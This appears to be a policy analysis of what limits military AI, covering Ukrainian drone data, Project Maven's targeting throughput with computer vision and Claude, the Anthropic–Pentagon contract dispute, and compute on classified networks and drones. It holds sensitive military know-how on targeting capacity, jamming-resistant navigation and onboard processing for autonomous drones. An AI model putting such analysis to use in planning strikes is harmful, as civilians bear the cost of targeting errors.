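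After its X2 drone failed, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new drone, the X10D. The X10D resists jamming and can navigate without GPS at heights of up to 300 metres, while the earlier method worked only below 30. Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. The company needed information about how the X2 had failed rather than more footage of Russian tanks, and it improved navigation using its own internal data and better algorithms.

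Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at once on a Ukrainian range in 2024. The drone then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces struck with rockets. Ukraine ordered more than 200, but the company could build only 120 a year, so manufacturing became the limit once the drone worked. Steckler says that companies backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also succeeded after testing at the front, and that their drones have now flown thousands of missions.

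### Why old data loses value

Both the Lancet and the X10D improved through continuing feedback. A fixed archive of battlefield data becomes less useful as the war changes. CEPA, a research centre in Washington, gives the example of Russian tanks that crews have covered with cages, improvised armour or camouflage. A model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them as tanks.

Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, so a model that has correctly learned what a howitzer looks like will also detect fake ones. If labellers mistook a decoy for the real thing, the training data contains the same error. Jamming can also make recordings less useful, because it forces drone makers to change frequencies, cameras and ways of navigating. Steckler reports that units have lowered the resolution of the images their drones send to avoid detection, and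 a model trained on sharp video may do worse on them.

A simple model shows what this does to an archive. Let $K$ be the useful amount of labelled data, $r$ the amount added each month and $\delta$ the rate at which data loses its value:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=r-\delta K$$

$K$ settles at $r/\delta$ if the inflow is steady, and halves every $\ln 2/\delta$ months if there is none. For illustration, suppose the half-life is six months. One country receives a copy of 5 million frames and nothing afterwards, while another starts with no data but labels 500,000 new frames every month. The table shows how much useful data each would have, in millions of frames.

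| Months | One-off copy | Steady inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

The country with the inflow of data overtakes the other after about seven months. The real half-life must vary widely between kinds of data. A tank's hull stays the same for decades, so old pictures of it remain useful, but a record of the frequencies an enemy jams may be useless within weeks.

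Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and cruise missiles by sound, can adapt quickly to a new type of drone with little data. Its team has to make new recordings, because those made before the drone first flew can't include its sound. According to CSIS, the team needs about a week to record enough to retrain the model, and then updates every station remotely.

Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating gives Ukraine its advantage. If she is right, allies who train on Ukraine's platform gain most from its updates. The delay in releasing data to British firms therefore does some harm, though probably not much if it lasts only weeks and the firms are studying vehicles rather than jamming. New combat recordings will stop arriving when the war ends.

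### What the case cannot settle

Because Ukraine's survival was at stake, money, volunteers and looser rules came along with the recordings, and soldiers accepted risks that a peacetime army would not. Ruzic concludes that other countries can borrow specific methods from Ukraine but can't reproduce these conditions without a comparable war. An analyst whom Steckler interviewed said that even in Ukraine, senior leaders resisted FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones as too crude, until demand from the front overrode their objections.

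There is also no control group, since no comparable country fought the same war without the archive. Russia is a poor substitute because it differs in money, industry and access to chips. Units that received guidance modules early may have had better pilots or easier targets than those that did not, and nobody has published figures that would separate the modules' effect from these differences.

The ministry could run a cleaner test at fairly low cost by training the same small model twice, once on public images alone and once with Avengers data added, and comparing the results on the test set it already keeps separate. Repeating this with data of different ages would also show how long the data takes to lose half its value. The ministry does not appear to have published such a comparison, so the value of an additional labelled frame from the front remains unknown even in Ukraine, which has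 the most of them.

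## What raised the output of Project Maven?

Project Maven, the main American programme for finding and processing targets with AI, raised its output by adding, in turn, labelled drone video, better vision models, links between data feeds, more users and a language model. The links between feeds probably contributed most, although officials often credit the models. The Pentagon began the programme in April 2017. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which lets staff see detections on a map, compare the available weapons and order a strike.

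The most cited measure of Maven's output comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone images. The official spoke to the reporter Katrina Manson for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to Steckler's account of the figures, American forces processed fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once the system also included Anthropic's language model Claude. It is unclear what counts as processing a target. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, gives 5,000 as the number of targets America could identify and hit in a day, which is a much stronger claim. Data feeds and users also multiplied over the same years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of computer vision or Claude.

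### Labelled video and early models

In 2017 the Pentagon had far more video than it could use. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds. Some footage went unwatched. Project Maven lacked labels, and training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

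The first models reached the Middle East and Somalia that December. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the team had trained its early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they had data from a place where they would be used. They still did badly. Manson explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that the software checked each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

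The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them. This person persuaded them to try again and helped adjust how the software displayed its findings. One concern was that a mark on the screen might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Engineers may have improved the models in the meantime, but Manson gives much of the credit to the person who sat with the analysts. She adds that the system remained "extremely shonky" for years.

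The number of models soon stopped limiting the programme's output. In 2021–22 it cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

A later project shows more clearly that a good dataset isn't enough. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to buy cheap drones for a possible war over Taiwan, and the Maven team collected a huge new set of images of Chinese ships for it. Manson understands that this is still the best such collection. The resulting algorithms could recognise Chinese destroyers in video demonstrations, but they sometimes lost a ship when there was sea spray on the lens. Engineers also had great trouble fitting the algorithms to the drones, and the drone makers preferred their own software, which they had apparently trained on less data.

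Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, nevertheless thinks that data is still scarce for choosing targets. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls the main barriers to computer vision institutional, cultural and procedural, but lists data constraints and secrecy as the most persistent. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Telling them apart requires more detailed, regularly updated labels on images that are often too secret for developers to see.

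### Putting the feeds on one screen

Google, Maven's first major partner, left in 2018 after employees protested against military work. The programme's founding chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, turned to Palantir, which built a pilot of the Maven Smart System in about six months. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Before that, analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.

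Cukor recalled in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and only 3 percent analysing it. A standard formula shows what this would mean. If a tool makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Even a model that did the analysis ($f=0.03$) instantly would have sped up the whole job by only 3 percent. Gathering the data ($f=0.97$) 14 times faster would have made the whole job ten times faster, the gain that the NGA official credits to computer vision. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and some of the time he counts as gathering may have gone into searching video, which vision models do speed up. Still, his figures suggest that the links between feeds produced much of the gain.

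Stanley similarly told Congress that "the world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow". His office now runs the Maven Smart System, so he has some interest in saying so.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the platform in 2023 and 2024 in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the corps, with about 20 people choosing targets, matched a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a hundredfold saving in labour, but sensors and communications also improved over those twenty years, and an exercise is easier than a war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, reported a smaller gain. He said that computer vision had helped analysts get through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

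Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a May 2024 contract also opened the platform to thousands of users at five commands. It had more than 20,000 users a year later and more than 50,000 by May 2026. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the added users slowed the system for a while because its computing power had not grown since 2017. More users don't automatically mean more targets, but a shared map becomes more useful as more units add their aircraft, weapons and troops to it.

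### Adding Claude

The Pentagon connected Claude to Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

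If the official's figures are right, Claude raised output fivefold although Anthropic had trained it for general use. That would be strong evidence against the view that a lack of military data always limits military AI. But Claude joined a platform that already had many data feeds, detections and trained users, and it would have had much less to work with in 2017. A language model can't find patterns in feeds that nobody has connected, so part of the gain came from the earlier work.

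### Why speed is not accuracy

Published measurements of Maven's accuracy are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy in December 2017, about a week into the first combat trials. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The later test may have been harder, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent doesn't show that the models got worse. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure, so outsiders can't tell whether accuracy rose along with speed.

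People still check detections, and a commander still makes the final decision to strike. But with the same staff, more targets leave less time to check each one. A hypothetical cell of 20 people who work twelve hours a day and only review targets would have 144 minutes of working time per target at 100 targets a day, about 14 minutes at 1,000, and less than 3 at 5,000. If they wrongly approved one target in a hundred at every speed, their mistakes would rise from one a day to 50. Real cells are larger, and the real error rate is secret. In the system Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, people were involved at six points in a decision to strike. Computers were replacing them at three, and at another the human role was becoming supervisory.

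Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, and the rest of the increase in deaths came from more strikes. The figures can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, because President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. They also don't support claims that Maven made strikes safer.

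A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor says that it was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but someone misjudged who was in it.

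### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The war with Iran is the first large test of how much target processing a campaign can use. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The table compares these figures with the NGA official's.

| | Targets a day | Over 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed capacity before computer vision | under 100 | under 3,800 |
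| Claimed capacity with computer vision | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| Claimed capacity with Claude | 5,000 | 190,000 |
| Struck on the first day | about 1,000 | – |
| Struck on average | about 340 | over 13,000 |

On these figures, the campaign needed the increase in capacity from computer vision but not the further increase claimed with Claude. The average was well above what the official says was possible before computer vision, but only about 7 percent of the capacity claimed with Claude. Even the first day's total was about what computer vision was supposed to allow without a language model. For most of the campaign, the limit was probably somewhere after target processing, so a faster Maven would have added few strikes.

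That limit could be weapons, aircraft and their crews, or the time people need for review. There is some evidence that it is weapons. Stanley said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Armed forces don't usually ask for such a picture when they have plenty of munitions. Commanders may also have run out of targets worth hitting.

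The comparison has several weaknesses. Staff may have examined and rejected thousands of targets beyond those struck. Planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. Some days were busier than the average, and 5,000 may be a peak that no staff could sustain. Most importantly, spare capacity can still be useful, because a missile launcher may move within minutes. Stanley told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. A count of strikes doesn't show how many fleeting targets the Americans hit only because the system was fast.

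The number of targets also does not show whether the right things were hit. One strike on the first day destroyed a girls' school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The site had once belonged to a naval base, but the school was listed online and its playgrounds were visible from space. Current, well-checked data about the site might have prevented the strike, but faster processing would not have. Despite the number of targets, the bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic or operational results, according to Steckler.

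### The dispute with Anthropic

Once Maven relied on Claude, its output also depended on access to a company's model, which a contract dispute could end. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

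Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had previously accepted, prohibited using its AI for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. This timeline comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

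The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies, not a supplier, should govern how it uses a model. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". The department also denies that it conducts mass surveillance at home, and points to its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic wanted assurances on both points in the contract.

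Both sides' positions were more complicated than the public argument suggested. Anthropic was open to some work on autonomy. Manson reports that it entered a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms but was not selected. She also questions how much the company could see of what users did with Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon was using Claude in a war while declaring it a security risk.

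President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in his department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. The government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

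Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public rather than responded to a credible threat. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by that law.

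Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he failed to give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

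### Can other models replace Claude?

Replacing Claude took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had ordered, which ended on 2 September. On 11 September officials still had classified work to move and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In late October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. Michael had explained earlier in the year that the switch was difficult because his department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and because connecting a model to classified systems takes much more work than switching it on in a public cloud.

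The Pentagon has since made agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that Stanley, who announced the agreements, described the companies as a mixture of cloud providers, leading AI laboratories and developers of open models. The agreements only allow work to begin, and not all eight companies sell a direct substitute for Claude.

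The shortage of suitable models is therefore probably temporary. Several companies now make language models at least as capable as the version of Claude that Maven first used in 2024, and Palantir says its software works with many models. The delay came mostly from security and integration, which the Pentagon can prepare for by keeping a second model connected. Even if losing Claude had cut Maven's capacity from 5,000 targets a day to 1,000, Maven could still have handled nearly three times the average number struck each day in Iran. Staff would have had more work per target and might have missed some targets that moved, but the number of strikes might hardly have changed.

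Rival suppliers help only as long as they accept the Pentagon's terms. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and returned to military work in 2025, which shows that a company's position can change. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offer more protection against losing a supplier. The Pentagon can run one on its own computers, and the developer can't later withdraw it. The Pentagon would still have to test the model, connect it to its systems, and supply the computing power and staff to run it.

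Palantir may be harder to replace than Anthropic. Palantir licenses the Maven Smart System to the armed forces and owns it, even though public money paid for its development. A new language model can use the data feeds that Palantir has already connected, but replacing the platform would mean reconnecting them all and retraining more than 50,000 users.

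## Where does computing power run short?

Computing power probably runs short in two places: on the Pentagon's classified networks, where only approved hardware may run a model, and on small drones, which are too light and cheap to carry a powerful processor. Training a large model takes far more computing power than either, but armed forces mostly leave that to companies. Spare capacity for one of these uses does little for the others because they need different hardware, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a data centre.

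### Why companies do most of the training

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ active parameters (the ones it uses for a given token) needs about $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes. Training it on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations. Assume 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Training then takes $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations. The Pentagon's wartime AI agents, whose workload comes up below, would need about 180 years to use as much.

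A company can spread that cost over all its customers, and the finished model is a file that anyone with permission can copy onto a military network. Stanley told Congress that the leading AI laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025 and that private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion. He wants his office to use that investment rather than try to outspend it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar account in remarks reported by George Washington University, naming Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google as the companies spending hundreds of billions.

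Models for recognising objects or steering are much smaller than frontier models, and training them is rarely hard to afford. Swift, the racing drone, needed only a desktop computer for its training. The Pentagon would need large training centres of its own mainly if it wanted to train a frontier-sized model on secret data, as Stanley proposes.

### How many chips do 894 million tokens a day need?

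Stanley told a technology conference in May 2026 that "compute is a bottleneck". According to DefenseScoop, he said that during the Iran war network use rose fourfold and "agentic workflows", in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, used 894 million tokens a day. A week later he told Congress that the number of users had increased fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. Both statements show rapid growth in demand, but he did not say in either how much hardware the Pentagon had or how long users waited.

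The token count allows a rough estimate of the load. With the same assumed model,

$$2\times10^{11}\times 8.94\times10^{8}\approx1.8\times10^{20}$$

operations a day, or about $2\times10^{15}$ a second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and newer chips are more than twice as fast. At full speed, two or three H100s would be enough.

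Chips that run language models don't reach full speed because they have to fetch all the active parameters from memory to write one token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters at one byte each, that is 100 gigabytes. Fetching them takes about 30 milliseconds at the speed of an H100's memory, while the arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds. A chip that serves one request at a time therefore uses less than 1 percent of its computing capacity. Operators get around this by handling many requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them.

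| Share of full speed achieved | H100s needed for the average load |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 210 |
| 10% | about 21 |
| 40% | about 5 |

Ten percent is a fairly cautious assumption for a busy service. It implies that the average wartime load needed about 20 chips, which would fit into three servers. At an assumed commercial price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the load would cost about 9,000 dollars a day.

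This estimate leaves out peaks in demand, and the first day of the war brought about three times as many strikes as the average day. Stanley's figure may also count only the text that agents wrote, although they also read long files and reread their own notes at every step. A cautious planner would want a second set of chips at another site, particularly after Iran struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The requirement rises to about 4,300 chips if agents read 20 tokens for each one they write, the busiest hour is five times the average, and the Pentagon keeps a complete spare set. That is probably too many, because chips read text more efficiently than they write it. Even that many would cost about 170 million dollars, at 40,000 dollars per chip including its share of the server.

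Other programmes need chips too. Running a large detector on a thousand live video streams would take about three times as much computing power as the agents did. Half a million daily users of GenAI.mil, if each used 20,000 tokens, would occupy another 230 chips.

Future demand could be far greater. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil. Stanley had told Congress in May that the platform already had over 60,000 agents, so access to agents, or the definition of one, may vary. If agents used a million tokens a day for each of the department's 3 million people, the average load would need about 70,000 H100s. Stanley may well be right about the years ahead, but his token count doesn't show that chips were short in May.

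Better evidence of an actual shortage comes from the year before, when Maven slowed down for lack of computing power. A system can run short even when the chips it needs are cheap, if nobody has bought them and installed them on the right network.

### Why approved hardware may be scarcer than chips

The United States keeps unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data on separate networks. An idle chip on one network can't take over work from another, so each needs enough hardware for its own busiest hour.

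Each network also needs its own copy of every model. A frontier model may have a trillion parameters, even if it uses only a tenth of them for any one token. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills the memory of 13 H100s. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon wanted several. Just holding four models in memory on two classified networks, with a spare copy of each, would take about 208 chips. That is ten times the average load estimated above, and most of those chips would sit idle much of the time.

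The hardware must also be in an approved building. Work on the most sensitive intelligence takes place in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are sealed rooms accredited by security officials. In July the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it would put its AI platform inside such facilities, with the contractor Leidos handling accreditation and security. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This fits the estimate above, though both companies have a commercial interest in that view. Software approval adds further delay. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley said that an authority to operate can take up to two years.

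Some firms specialise in getting commercial models onto government networks securely. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market is probably worth 2 billion dollars. If he is roughly right, the Pentagon and other agencies pay far more for secure access than the chips for Maven's agents would cost.

The Pentagon evidently found enough hardware to run the models that replaced Claude, though it was at war for part of the changeover. By 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, and it had moved all of Maven's work months earlier, Michael said. He added that Maven's users found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both Claude and ChatGPT, so he at least saw no sign that the change had slowed them down.

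The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes a problem of organisation more than of quantity. It calls the current practice of buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips as the need arises "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Joining up those clusters would let programmes on the same network share their spare capacity, but Secret and Top Secret work still could not share a chip unless the security rules also changed.

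### What the Pentagon has bought since

So far the Pentagon has announced far more than it has built. Stanley's plan, called the AI Arsenal, has three tiers.

| Tier | Electric power | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National centres | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest models on secret data |
| Regional centres | 10 megawatts or more | Fine-tuning and serving particular commands |
| Mobile units | Up to 1 megawatt | Analysing video and signals near the front, even without a connection |

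At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a national centre could run 50,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of that speed, together they could train the model assumed above in about a week. Even a one-megawatt mobile unit could run 500 chips, many times what the agents needed on average. The plan makes sense for training secret models or for a large rise in the use of agents, but it is hard to justify based on the load in May.

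The department requested $46.0 billion for this kind of infrastructure in the 2027 budget. That sum probably includes the AI Arsenal, a $29.5 billion request for SCIF-accredited data centres and their first chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The $46.0 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Congress has not passed. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a package of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). President Trump asked for the package again on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) calls the full defence request a long shot.

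A smaller amount may still get through. According to *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, the Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. Newsroom America lists the priorities as missile defence, drones and munitions, so AI data centres may get little of it.

Companies have moved faster. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and NVIDIA plan "AI factories" with 100,000 chips for the federal government. If enough of those chips went to the Pentagon and were on the right networks, they would meet its needs even with agents for every employee. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that AWS has also opened a cloud for contractors' work classified as Secret and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion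 in credits. Credits this large are unusual for something in desperately short supply, though a company may accept a loss to win customers.

AWS chose the weapons maker Anduril as its preferred national security provider in a venture to build mobile data centres for units in the field (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*).

In November the Army offered companies land at nine bases for commercial data centres. According to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), the Army will not consider a data centre without its own power plant. This requirement suggests that electricity is harder to get than land or chips. The Army has only invited proposals, and a commercial data centre on a base adds no computing power to a classified network unless it is accredited. Stanley says new infrastructure usually takes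 three to five years and plans to use companies' existing capacity in the meantime.

### What a drone can carry

Every gram of onboard computer shortens a drone's flight. The power a multicopter needs to hover rises with its mass $m$ as $m^{3/2}$. A 3-kilogram drone that draws 400 watts in the air and has a 150 watt-hour battery can fly for about 22.5 minutes. Adding a 15-watt computer that weighs 200 grams with its case and heat sink cuts this to about 20 minutes. Most of the loss comes from the weight, as the electricity alone would shorten the flight by less than a minute.

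Heat is another limit, because a processor in a case sealed against dust and rain has to slow down when it gets too hot. Delay is also a limit, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres while its software spends a tenth of a second on an image. A language model with 7 billion parameters, running on a small board whose memory delivers 70 gigabytes a second, writes about ten tokens a second, so the drone flies about 200 metres before the model finishes a 100-token answer. Steckler finds that reasoning models on drones take far longer to decide than combat allows.

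He also reports that the best detectors for small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The company Ultralytics publishes scores for YOLO11, a widely used family of detectors, that show a similar gap. Those scores are from tests on everyday photographs and use a stricter form of the mAP measure described earlier.

| Version of YOLO11 | Billion operations per image | mAP | Shortfall from the largest |
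|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 6.5 | 39.5 | 28% |
| Small | 21.5 | 47.0 | 14% |
| Medium | 68.0 | 51.5 | 6% |
| Extra large | 194.9 | 54.7 | – |

The 30 percent loss therefore comes from using the smallest model, and a drone with a somewhat better processor would lose much less. The gains from larger models also shrink quickly. The largest version needs nearly three times as much computation as the medium one and scores 3.2 points higher. Steckler notes that detectors of the type usually fielded on drones have largely stopped improving on standard tests, so beyond a certain point a faster chip won't help them much.

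Both sides in Ukraine use drones with NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small boards that combine a processor with memory. Investigators found a Jetson TX2, a product from 2017, in the Russian Lancet. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, contained a newer Jetson Orin, so export controls had not kept Russia from getting the chips. The American-made Skydio X10D, which Ukraine flies, also carries an Orin. The largest YOLO11 model needs about 6 trillion operations a second to process 30 images a second. A TX2 can do only 1.3 trillion, which is more than enough for the nano version, while most Orin modules could run a medium or large one.

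For cheap drones, the main obstacle is price. A basic Orin board costs about 250 dollars, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of a Lancet but half the price of a 500-dollar FPV drone. For 2 million drones a year, the boards would cost 500 million dollars. This helps explain why Ukrainian developers prefer cheap chips, which are enough for following a marked target. Telling a working tank from a wreck, or a friend from an enemy, takes more computing power, and a lack of it may well be one reason fully autonomous drones are so rare. But more computing power alone would not make such decisions reliable. Steckler adds that navigation without GPS works best with several kinds of sensor, each of which adds weight and uses more electricity.

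### Would a shortage be catastrophic?

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, wrote in a newspaper essay in May that a shortfall in data storage and computing "could be catastrophic". According to Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, he argues that nearly every military function depends on data, that the side that senses and decides faster should win, and that Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show that enemies take such centres seriously. He also points to AI-assisted targeting in Iran and increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine.

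None of these examples measures a shortage. American target processing in Iran had spare capacity, according to official figures. The drones in Ukraine depend on small processors that no data centre can replace. Deptula has long experience of air campaigns, but he is the dean of the Mitchell Institute, which promotes air and space power, and he wrote while many Americans were opposing new data centres. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that after a lawsuit accused data centres in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting their surroundings, the Justice Department also argued in court that they were needed for national security.

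A sudden loss of computing power is more dangerous than a slow shortage. Michael recalled asking himself what would happen if the software went down during a fight. A corps that relies on Maven to choose targets with a small staff can't quickly return to the old method. Protecting against such a failure requires spare, approved hardware in several places and staff who practise working without the software, and one very large data centre would provide neither.

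## Are skilled people the missing input?

Skilled people are the missing input mainly in buying and testing military AI. The evidence is weaker for building models and connecting them to military systems, because companies can do much of that work. The answer depends on whether an armed force has to employ the people itself.

| People | Their work | Can companies supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Building and training new models | Yes, by selling access to finished models |
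| Engineers | Adapting models and connecting them to military data and equipment | Mostly, if the engineers can get security clearance |
| Buyers and testers | Defining needs, judging bids, checking that systems work | Partly, but officials have to make the decisions |
| Troops | Using the systems and noticing their mistakes | No |

### What AI researchers said in 2022

The best-known evidence that people matter more than computing power comes from a survey of civilians. In June and July 2022, CSET asked American AI researchers how much computing power they used, what made projects succeed, what they would buy with more money and why they had rejected or changed projects (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*). The 2023 report on the survey had more than 400 respondents, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 500.

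CSET found that more respondents named talent than computing power as important for success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on which projects to pursue. Respondents also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. Academic and company researchers gave similar answers, but researchers who already used a lot of computing power wanted more of it.

When asked why they had revised projects, however, over three quarters of respondents cited too little computing power, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This may be because a project short of computing power can continue with a smaller model, while one without data or staff never starts. Computing power had contributed most to AI progress over the past ten years, according to 59 percent, but only 40 percent expected it to contribute most over the next ten, and the share choosing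 algorithms rose. CSET warned that researchers might be overrating their own importance.

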